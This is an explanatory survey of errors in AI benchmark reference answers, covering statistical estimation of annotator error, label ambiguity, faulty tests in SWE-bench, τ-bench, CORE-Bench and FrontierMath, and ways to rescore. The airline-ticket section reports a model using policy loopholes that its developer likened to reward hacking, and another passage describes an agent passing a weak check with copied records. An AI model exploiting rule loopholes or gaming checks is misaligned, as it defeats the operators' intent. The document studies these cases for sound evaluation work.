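Sometimes no reviewer is clearly better than the people or models under review. Statisticians have methods for estimating everyone's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. In outline, it works like this:

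1. Guess the true answer to each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates by comparing the observer's answers with the guesses.
3. Estimate the true answers again, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A simplified version with three models shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions, make independent errors, and do better than guessing. Each model is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. For any two models with accuracies *a* and *b*:

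2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

If A and B agree on 82% of the questions and each agrees with C on 74%, the left side is 0.64 for A and B and 0.48 for each pair that includes C. The equations then have one solution, with A and B right 90% of the time and C right 80% of the time, and we can find it without knowing the right answer to any question.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of the disease. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of sick people in each population. Each population provides three independent frequencies, so there are six equations. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that, among patients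 with the same true condition, an error by one test does not make an error by the other more likely.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school data and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium data had the disease. It also estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine missed 3.1%. These estimates were close to the results for 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, among whom Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

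Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests don't fit that description very well, although the culture results suggest the assumption did little harm here. Hawkins and colleagues call the independence assumption highly questionable in most cases.

Suppose the assumption fails in the three-model example because A and B are similar and make most of their mistakes together. They are still right 90% of the time, but they now agree on 95% of the questions. C is still right 80% of the time and agrees with each of them on 74%. The same calculation estimates accuracy at 97.4% for A and B and 75.3% for C. A and B look better because their shared errors count as evidence that both are right, and C looks worse because it disagrees with them. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*,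 studied how dependent errors affect such estimates.

You can't detect the problem from the agreement rates alone, because they would be exactly the same if A and B really were 97.4% accurate, C were 75.3% accurate and all their errors were independent. The FDA similarly warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well but give very different accuracy estimates.

Language models often make the same mistakes, so they resemble A and B more than an X-ray and a blood test. The shared wrong answers on MMStar were one sign of this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A method that starts from the majority answer and trusts the models that agree with it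 could therefore penalize the best model when it is right and the majority is wrong.

Evaluators can't always tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. It also reports that more accurate models had more errors in common. As with MMStar, wrong answer keys may explain part of that pattern, since they cause a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

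Hard questions can also lead models to err on the same items, even when the models have nothing else in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accounted for this by simulating how a panel of nine AI judges would vote if they erred independently on items of the same difficulty, then comparing the simulated majority with the real one. It estimated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

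The calculation can account for this dependence. The recent analysis of chlamydia tests groups the two DNA tests together, because they detect the same thing and may fail together, and treats the other two tests as independent of that group. Evaluators could group models by family in the same way, but the Google and Writer models would probably have been in separate groups.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training text, synthetic data and training methods. Without that assumption, agreement gives a range of values consistent with the data rather than a single estimate. The width of that range depends on what else the evaluator knows about the models' accuracy, and one way to learn more is to have experts check a random sample of answers.

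## Telling a mistake from a question with several defensible answers

Annotators can disagree because some of them made a mistake, or because the item has more than one defensible answer. Someone who made a mistake would withdraw the label after looking again. Careful people who interpret an ambiguous item differently tend to keep their answers, even after reading each other's reasons.

Language researchers call this lasting disagreement human label variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from error by whether the reasons behind the labels are valid. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives carelessness, misunderstood instructions and problems with the labelling software as examples of invalid reasons.

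### What a majority vote hides

Many references keep only the most popular label. Suppose ten annotators read "Sam ate some of the cake" and have to say whether Sam left any. Six answer "yes" and four answer "can't tell". The majority label is "yes", but the same count can have very different explanations:

| After a second look | Reason | Best reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their answer | "Some" usually suggests "not all", but the sentence is also true if Sam ate the whole cake | Either |
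| The four switch to "yes" | They had misread the question | "Yes" |
| The six switch to "can't tell" | They had missed an instruction to count only what the sentence strictly guarantees | "Can't tell" |

A model that answers "can't tell" loses the point in all three cases and deserves to lose it in only one.

A bigger panel makes the vote steadier but doesn't separate mistakes from defensible answers. If 60% of all possible annotators would say "yes" and the rest "can't tell", a new panel of ten would favour "can't tell" about one time in six and tie about one time in five. A panel of a thousand would almost always favour "yes", but the count still wouldn't show whether the other 40% had misread the question.

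### Photographs with several right labels

ImageNet gives each photo one label, even if several objects are equally easy to see. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set to allow several labels per photo. They had six image models propose labels and kept the original label without review if the models all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photos, crowd workers judged up to eight proposed labels side by side, with five workers on each task. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photos. The researchers dropped the 3,163 photos left without a label.

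A model's answer counted as right if it matched any accepted label. By this standard, the original labels were right on 90.02% of the photos, and two models did slightly better, at 90.54% and 90.55%.

The new labels also suggest that models had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to use. Photos labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are separate ImageNet categories. A model that picked at random among the acceptable labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. The computer may be the most prominent object in some of these photos, but the models did better than random choice in many such categories.

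In a separate 2020 project, experts reviewed the answers of about 70 models on 20,000 validation photos and recorded every answer they accepted. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) used these labels to test a newer model, which still made 676 apparent mistakes. The five researchers reviewed them all and decided that 298 (44%) should not count as mistakes, because the answer was right, the case was unclear or the reference was faulty. The share was similar for a second model's new answers (92 of 198) and for a sample of errors on ImageNetV2 (47 of 100).

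The earlier experts had rejected 455 of the 676 answers, but the new panel cleared at least 77 of these. One difficult photo showed a yellow car with no other sign that it was a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city, and confirmed the model's answer of "taxi" by finding pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and licence plate design.

About 40% of the 378 remaining mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Like much of the physics audit, the review covered only apparent mistakes, and the reviewers could see the model's answers.

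Estimates of how many photos have several right labels depend on how hard annotators look. For ImageNet, they range from 11.0% in the 2021 study of ten datasets to 33.3% in the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. Volkov's team first asked annotators to label every object, and they found some only a few dozen pixels wide that people could recognise only from context. The labels then depended on each annotator's persistence, so the team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) counts several labels on about 16% of photos in ImageNet and 48% in ImageNetV2. Those last two figures come from different relabelling projects, so the procedures may explain part of the gap.

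### Sentences that people read differently

In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement on this task is just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 online raters per pair to judge, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

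If a pair has one true answer and raters only add noise, the ratings should form a single hump around that answer. If people fall into two camps, there should be two humps, and new raters should split the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and tested whether a model with one hump or a model with several predicted them better. Most pairs had one hump, but about 20% had a substantial second one. Where the two models differed, the one with extra humps nearly always predicted the unseen ratings better. In one pair, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

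Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a further experiment, the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that inattention should widen a peak in the distribution of ratings, not split it in two. The evidence for separate peaks was also stronger with sentences than with single words.

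These results show that the disagreement is repeatable, but not that both answers are defensible. If a sentence leads 40% of readers to the same misreading, a new group of raters will split the same way.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the VariErr dataset to separate mistakes from defensible answers by asking annotators to reconsider their labels. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, the same four people saw every label and reason, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

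| Stage | Different labels across the 500 items | Labels per item | Agreement (1 = complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that an author still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 labels, or about 15%. Many items still had more than one label, so much of the disagreement remained after they reconsidered. The rise in agreement is partly automatic, especially in the last row, because removing labels that other people reject leaves the ones they share.

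The two checks can lead to different conclusions. In one item, the text states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as five or six cents each, and annotators judged the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for the label, which two of the other three annotators accepted. The label is therefore an error according to the annotator who gave it, but defensible according to those two. All four accepted the answer "neither", since the text gives no upper limit.

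VariErr also shows how poorly popularity separates errors from minority views. A hundred crowd workers had labelled the same items for an earlier dataset, ChaosNLI. Of the 100 VariErr labels that the fewest crowd workers had chosen, only 35 were errors. At least one annotator had given and stood by each of the other 65, but a majority vote would have discarded them. Ranking the labels by the other three annotators' judgements put 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, found 46. Methods that track a classifier during training found about 18 to 24.

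Each annotator spent about 41 hours on VariErr's two rounds, which adds up to nearly 20 minutes of work per item. *EVADE* (2025) studies whether language models can write and check the reasons instead of people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr's repeated judgements to separate the difficulty of an item from stable differences between annotators. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) provides texts with several people's annotations and detailed comments on each, so that others can study why readers disagreed.

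### Whether disagreement is noise or information

The argument for treating disagreement as information is that some splits recur with new raters and that people still defend some of their labels after reflection. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes variation in inference as a feature of how people understand language, and argues that researchers need to find out why it arises as well as measure it.

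The argument also applies to datasets that record which AI replies people prefer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and that pure error accounts for less than a quarter of these disagreements. A single consensus label can therefore erase real differences in what people value.

Some disagreements end once people share what they know. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes its annotators' disagreements to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the first that came to mind, and predicts that they would agree if they could discuss the scenarios. Vasudevan and colleagues saw something similar in their panel, where one reviewer sometimes changed the outcome by noticing evidence that everyone else had missed.

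Other disagreements come from the task itself. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into ten types under three headings: uncertain meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. Better guidelines can remove some of these disagreements. A rule about what "some" implies would settle the cake example. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski object that strict rules would make the task less natural, when its purpose is to capture the inferences people ordinarily make.

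Whether disagreement among annotators points to a mistake depends largely on what the reference is supposed to measure. If it measures how people understand a sentence, a stable split among annotators is part of the right answer. But whether a car is a taxi is a question of fact, so a split there shows only that some annotators lacked the evidence.

### How the judge's strictness changes the error count

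Reviewers who accept the distinction still have to decide how clear a mistake must be before they count it. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Its test set has 8,552 pairs of replies, each labeled with the reply a person preferred. They used a language model to help flag 450 pairs whose labels seemed inconsistent with those of similar conversations.

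Song and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with a similar one and decide whether either label was wrong. They repeated this with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Standard | Wrong labels | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 191 | 2.2% |
| At least two of the three judges | 118 | 1.4% |
| All three judges | 38 | 0.4% |

The same comparisons therefore support an error count of either 38 or 191, about five times as high. Some of the 191 are outside the 450 flagged pairs because Gemini could also mark the other label in a comparison as wrong.

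Some labels were clearly wrong. In one conversation, a user who had been drinking asked about driving home, and the reply labelled as better suggested a test drive, while the other recommended a bus or an Uber. Many other cases were less clear. The judges were instructed to ignore toss-ups and confirm an error only if the label should be reversed, so each judge had to decide which cases were toss-ups. Gemini judged the label wrong in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%.

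Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to strictness, but strictness can't fully explain them. If the judges differed only in strictness, the lenient ones would confirm everything the strict ones did, and all three would agree on about 87% of the comparisons. They agreed on only 48%, so they also disagreed about which labels were wrong.

None of these numbers is an estimate for the whole test set. When Gemini judged randomly chosen pairs in the same way, it rejected 18.4% of their labels, compared with 31.5% for the flagged pairs. If the 18.4% rate held across the test set, Gemini would reject nearly 1,600 labels.

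Requiring the judges to be unanimous probably leaves clearer errors, but it does not prove that the human labels are wrong. Three other models disagreed with the human label on 87 to 95% of the unanimous cases, compared with 73 to 83% of Gemini's 191 cases and about 37% of the whole test set. However, the judges and the tested models may share the same preferences, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Having people reconsider their own labels, as in VariErr, would be a more independent check.

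### Four ways to score a disputed item

Evaluators can keep one answer, accept a set of answers, score the model against the whole distribution of human answers, or remove the item. Distribution-based scoring compares the probability that a model gives each answer with the share of people who chose it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest cross-entropy as the measure:

penalty = −(sum of *p* × ln *q* over the answers)

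Here *p* is the share of annotators who chose an answer and *q* is the model's probability for it. A lower penalty is better. For the cake question, where the annotators split 6 to 4, three models would score as follows:

| Model's probabilities for "yes" and "can't tell" | Majority answer only | Either answer accepted | Distribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1 point | 1 point | 0.98 |
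| 60% and 40% | 1 point | 1 point | 0.67 |
| 10% and 90% | 0 points | 1 point | 1.42 |

Scoring against one answer takes little effort and works well when an item has only one. On an ambiguous item, it rewards a model for guessing which answer the annotators favoured, as in the desktop computer example.

Scoring against a set of answers rewards any defensible answer, but gives a model no extra credit for recognising that there are several. The set also has to be complete. In the second model that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, nearly half of the new answers would have counted as mistakes if nobody had checked them.

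Accepting more answers makes the test easier, so the scores are not comparable with older ones. With Volkov and colleagues' labels, general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained five to six percentage points, while models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. One would expect this difference if the ImageNet-trained models had already learned patterns specific to the old labels, though some of the gains come from corrected labels.

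Scoring a model against the distribution of human answers rewards it for knowing how people divide, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the probabilities from BERT, a leading language model at the time, poorly matched the spread of human answers. The method also needs many annotators. If 60% of them choose an answer, that figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten annotators and five points with 100.

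Mistakes distort the distribution too. If the four people who answered "can't tell" had misread the question, the corrected distribution would be 100% "yes". The penalties would become 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30, and the 90% model would overtake the 60% model. So evaluators still need to separate mistakes from lasting disagreement before they score against a distribution.

Removing ambiguous questions limits the test to clear ones, so it can't show how a model handles ambiguity. If evaluators remove every item on which annotators disagree, they also lose hard questions with one right answer, such as the taxi question. Removal is tempting when many items are unclear, as in the medical audit.

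Vasudevan and colleagues instead selected 68 photos on which at least three of four strong models had made an obvious, major mistake, and checked the accepted labels by hand. The best of the four got 24 right, and a model not used in the selection got 42.

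## When the reference is a test program or a written rule

A programming task rarely has a single right answer, because many programs can fix the same bug. An AI agent handling a customer's request can also reach the same result in several ways. Evaluators therefore check what the finished work does or what state it leaves behind, using a test program, a target state or a written policy instead of an answer key.

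### What replaces the answer key

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. Each task starts from a real problem report and a programmer's fix. The model receives only the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

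τ-bench, from the software company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and a policy document tells the agent what it may do. The grader mainly checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database of orders or bookings.

In other benchmarks, a model gets written rules and the facts of a case, and has to reach a decision, such as how much tax someone owes. The reference answer often comes from a program that is supposed to follow the same rules.

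### Tests that ask for too much or too little

One SWE-bench task is to produce diagrams that show Python's type hints. The original programmer wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name. The task description doesn't include that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the original change fixed, but the tests check all three.

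Other tests are too weak to catch wrong answers. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, the November 2026 audit that found the tax and debtor errors, submitted replies with the right totals but the wrong budget verdicts. They received full marks because the grader only checked the totals. In WorkArena++, another benchmark, one task allowed at most one hour between appointments, but its checker allowed 24 hours. The submitted answers were constructed, so they show what the graders would accept but not how often real agents benefit.

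A reference solution can also break the policy it is supposed to follow. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from τ-bench. In one, a shop's policy requires customers to exchange an item for a different version of it, but the reference solution exchanges an item for itself. In the other, an airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, but the reference solution sends a $150 certificate to a customer who doesn't want to change or cancel. An agent that follows the policy therefore fails both tasks.

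The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems in their grading or description. The leaderboard's cleaned version keeps the other 26.

A sound test can also stop working as the software around it changes. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of its command-line benchmark. Nine of these tasks relied on something from the internet that had changed since the team built them. Eight others allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.958.

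### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew in 2024 that some SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes. It had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three working independently on each, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9% and progress had slowed. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

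| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions the task does not describe | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault reported | 56 | 40.6% |

Serious faults affected 59.4% of the difficult tasks, a figure people often misquote as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Those 362 tasks probably also contain most of the tests that accept wrong fixes, since o3 passed them consistently.

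If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they had probably seen those tasks in training. The scores were therefore unreliable, because correct fixes could fail and a model that remembered the original fix could pass a test that was otherwise nearly impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

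OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers formed their view before they saw the automatic analysis.

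This audit started from the whole public set and did find tests that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated details or memory.

### CORE-Bench and solutions nobody expected

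CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce results from published papers using the papers' code and data. In December 2025, the benchmark's makers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved it. The model's score had risen from 42% to 95% in two steps.

The larger gain came from changing the agent harness, not from correcting the reference. The score rose to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, instead of the standard one. Correcting the grading added the other 17 points. The makers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, regraded eight as correct and removed one task because its data was no longer online.

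Some of the errors came from how they set the accepted range. They ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, which for three runs is normally the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If the runs give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the interval is about 0.77 to 0.87. But if all three give exactly 0.82, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single number and an answer of 0.8200001 is marked wrong. The physics scorer that rejected an equivalent formula was too strict in much the same way.

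In other cases, the task allowed more than one interpretation, or Opus 4.5 used a correct method that the benchmark's makers had not anticipated. The best agents scored about 20% when the makers built the benchmark, so few solutions were good enough to reveal these problems.

The final score of 95.5% is hard to compare with the others on *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official results page, because only this top entry's score was checked manually. The runner-up's 62.2% comes from the automatic grader, which may have rejected some of its valid answers too. The 95.5% may also be too high, because the published account describes a review of only the rejected answers.

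### Errors that a reference and its checker share

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* examined nine benchmarks on applying written rules. For OpenExempt, the benchmark about property that debtors can protect from creditors, the audit reran the reference program and reproduced every published answer in the valuation task. This showed only that the code gives consistent results, which doesn't establish that the answers are correct.

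The audit found the fault by comparing two parts of the program that should have agreed. In the $8,200 conflict, one part applied an exemption once to a couple's car and gave $4,450 as the most they could protect. A later part applied the same exemption again to the remaining $3,750 and protected the whole car. Conflicts like this affected 33 of 100 records in one set of tasks.

The lower amounts also appeared in later questions as steps already solved. On 69 cases with some added assumptions, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 50 acceptable answers with the published steps, 68 with corrected steps and all 69 with no steps. The other two models were affected much less, giving 66 and 65 acceptable answers with the published steps and 69 with none. A faulty reference can therefore cause model errors as well as distort the count of them.

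Another shared error did not show in the final answer. In a tax case from DeonticBench, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law gives each of them a $2,000 exemption. The reference program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, but the total was still the correct $4,000, so the program passed. Removing the duplicate during the audit lowered the total to $2,000 and exposed the missing exemption. Of 618 reference programs whose outputs all matched their labels, 20 had a fault. These faults did not prove any label wrong, but they matter to anyone who trains a model on the programs or uses them as explanations.

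The audit also corrected three benchmarks and rescored answers that the models had already given:

| Correction | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax: a line of the form cannot go below zero | 209 → 224 of 300 | 241 → 261 of 300 | 195 → 220 of 300 |
| LegalBench SARA: the scorer reads decimals and zeros properly | 8 → 91 of 96 | 9 → 87 of 96 | 8 → 88 of 96 |
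| ConditionalQA: a missing answer counts as wrong | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

In one RuleArena case, the reference subtracted $8,192 in credits from $7,102 in tax and kept the result of −$1,090, although the form says to enter zero. Entering zero means the taxpayer owes $703 instead of receiving a $387 refund. Correcting the reference raised all three models' scores and didn't change their ranking, but Haiku lost a point on another case, where a different calculation had happened to match the faulty reference.

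The SARA jump came from an error in the scorer, which deleted decimal points and so read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It would also have accepted $2,594.87 for a reference of $259,487. The ConditionalQA scorer left unanswered questions out of the average, which favoured models that failed to return a usable answer.

The audit used language models to help interpret the policies, and no legal or tax specialist reviewed the findings. Many of its cases were selected deliberately, so they do not give an error rate for any of the nine benchmarks. For RuleArena, the audit kept other doubtful assumptions in the reference program, including the use of zero for a missing form in all 300 cases.

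### The airline ticket

The hardest cases are solutions that follow the wording of a rule but may defeat its purpose. The best-known example comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its airline does not let customers change the flights on a basic economy ticket, and the correct response in the answer key was to refuse such requests. But the policy also lets all customers, including those with basic economy tickets, change cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed that the customer pay for an upgrade and then change the flights, which the policy allows for the higher class. The benchmark counted this as a failure.

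Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that finding ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic's technical report on the model is more critical. It calls the solution a loophole, describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the ticket and made a new booking.

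Anthropic corrected the airline tasks and retested its models. Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 77.4%, so a tie became a lead of about ten points. The corrections covered several faults in the tasks and grading, and Anthropic does not report how much of the rise came from the loopholes. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later version, includes fixes from Anthropic and Amazon, but the announcement does not specify how it treats the upgrade route.

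### Valid solution or loophole?

Evaluators can start by asking which stated rule, if any, the solution breaks. The upgrade route breaks none. By contrast, one task in TheAgentCompany asks for correct password records for five users, but its file check accepts five copies of a single record. An agent that submitted those copies would pass that check but break the instructions. The stated rules have to include what a competent person would infer. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's investigating agents therefore read the surrounding code, because its conventions often settle what a short description leaves open.

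The purpose of the task also matters. CORE-Bench tasks are meant to reproduce a paper's result, and an unexpected method still does that. The airline's purpose is less clear. If it wants passengers to pay for flexibility, a customer who buys an upgrade has done so. Anthropic notes that the model sometimes considered moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, which is much harder to defend. If the airline wants nobody with a basic economy ticket to change flights at all, the upgrade defeats its purpose whether or not the customer is moved back.

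Whoever wrote the task can often settle the question after seeing the solution, as CORE-Bench's makers did. But task writers may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or too generous to an impressive answer. It helps if they judge the solution without knowing which model produced it, and give a reason that would apply to any other model.

A model shouldn't fail because of an author's intention that appears nowhere in the task. If the airline task's author did want a refusal, the fair remedy is to add that to the policy and run the models again, since old answers can't be rescored under a rule the models never saw. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* makes this distinction for SOP-Bench, where an account had four points for "no violation" and three for an offence that calls for closure. The original rule went by the highest score, so the right answer was "no action", but the key listed closure.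 The maintainers then changed the rule to put closures first and called it a clarification. That made the key right, but a model that had answered "no action" had correctly applied the rule it was given.

When Anthropic reran the test and stated that the policy was meant to prevent every way of changing a flight, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This suggests the model had misjudged an unclear policy rather than ignored a clear one. The result is less reassuring for a company whose policies have gaps nobody has noticed. Anthropic advises customers to spell out the outcome they want to prevent as well as the method.

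## Correcting the reference and reporting the new scores

Once reviewers confirm that an item is faulty, the benchmark's maintainers can correct the answer key, repair the question, drop the item, or keep it and mark it as uncertain. Their choice changes how hard the test is and determines whether anyone can reuse models' earlier answers.

### Four remedies

Correcting the key is the cheapest remedy. The question stays the same, so evaluators can regrade the answers they have stored.

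Models need to answer a repaired question again, because their earlier answers were to the old wording. The repair can also change the difficulty, since an added assumption that rules out a misreading may also hint at the method. In the physics audit, the right answer to one repaired question matched neither the old key nor the model's answer.

Evaluators can drop an item without writing a new answer, but this makes the test easier if the dropped items were harder than the rest. When reviewers can't settle on an answer, evaluators can mark the item as uncertain. They can then leave uncertain items out of the main score or report a range of scores that covers every way those items could be resolved.

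Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong for ten of them. A model is marked correct on 72 of the other 90 questions and on none of those ten. The ten are unusually hard, and the model actually answered four of them correctly.

| Treatment of the ten questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old key | 72/100 | 72% |
| Correct the key | 76/100 | 76% |
| Drop them | 72/90 | 80% |
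| Mark them as uncertain | 72/100 to 82/100 | 72–82% |

The model gave the same answers in every row. Dropping the questions produces a higher score than correcting them because it also removes six that the model really got wrong.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems, needed several of these remedies. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three faults that its maintainers dealt with in January 2026. The first was in the grader, so they regraded stored answers, and five model entries gained a point. The second was in the wording of a problem, so they reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10%, and two solved it. The third was in the wording of a public sample problem, which several models had correctly solved as misstated. The maintainers fixed the wording but left those scores unchanged because the public problems are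 only illustrations.

### FrontierMath version 2

The repairs that followed were much larger. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name to test expert-level reasoning. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. The finished benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

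Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. The estimated share of faulty problems still rose from one in 20 to more than two in five:

| Date | Basis of the figure | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random sample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | The estimate of 7% from the original release, raised as a precaution | 10% |
| May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review, before human review was complete | About 33% |
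| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed in version 2 | 42% |

The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In it, Epoch AI called the flagged errors "fatal", said that most of the flags were probably valid, and promised new scores after a thorough human review. The final share is higher than the one flagged in May, so either the review found more errors after the notice, or version 2 also fixes some non-fatal ones.

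The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems and left 338. Faults were about equally common in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%), but the maintainers removed a larger share of the faulty problems in Tier 4 (seven of 19) than in Tiers 1–3 (five of 128), perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair. Removing 14% of Tier 4's problems may have changed its difficulty as well as its accuracy.

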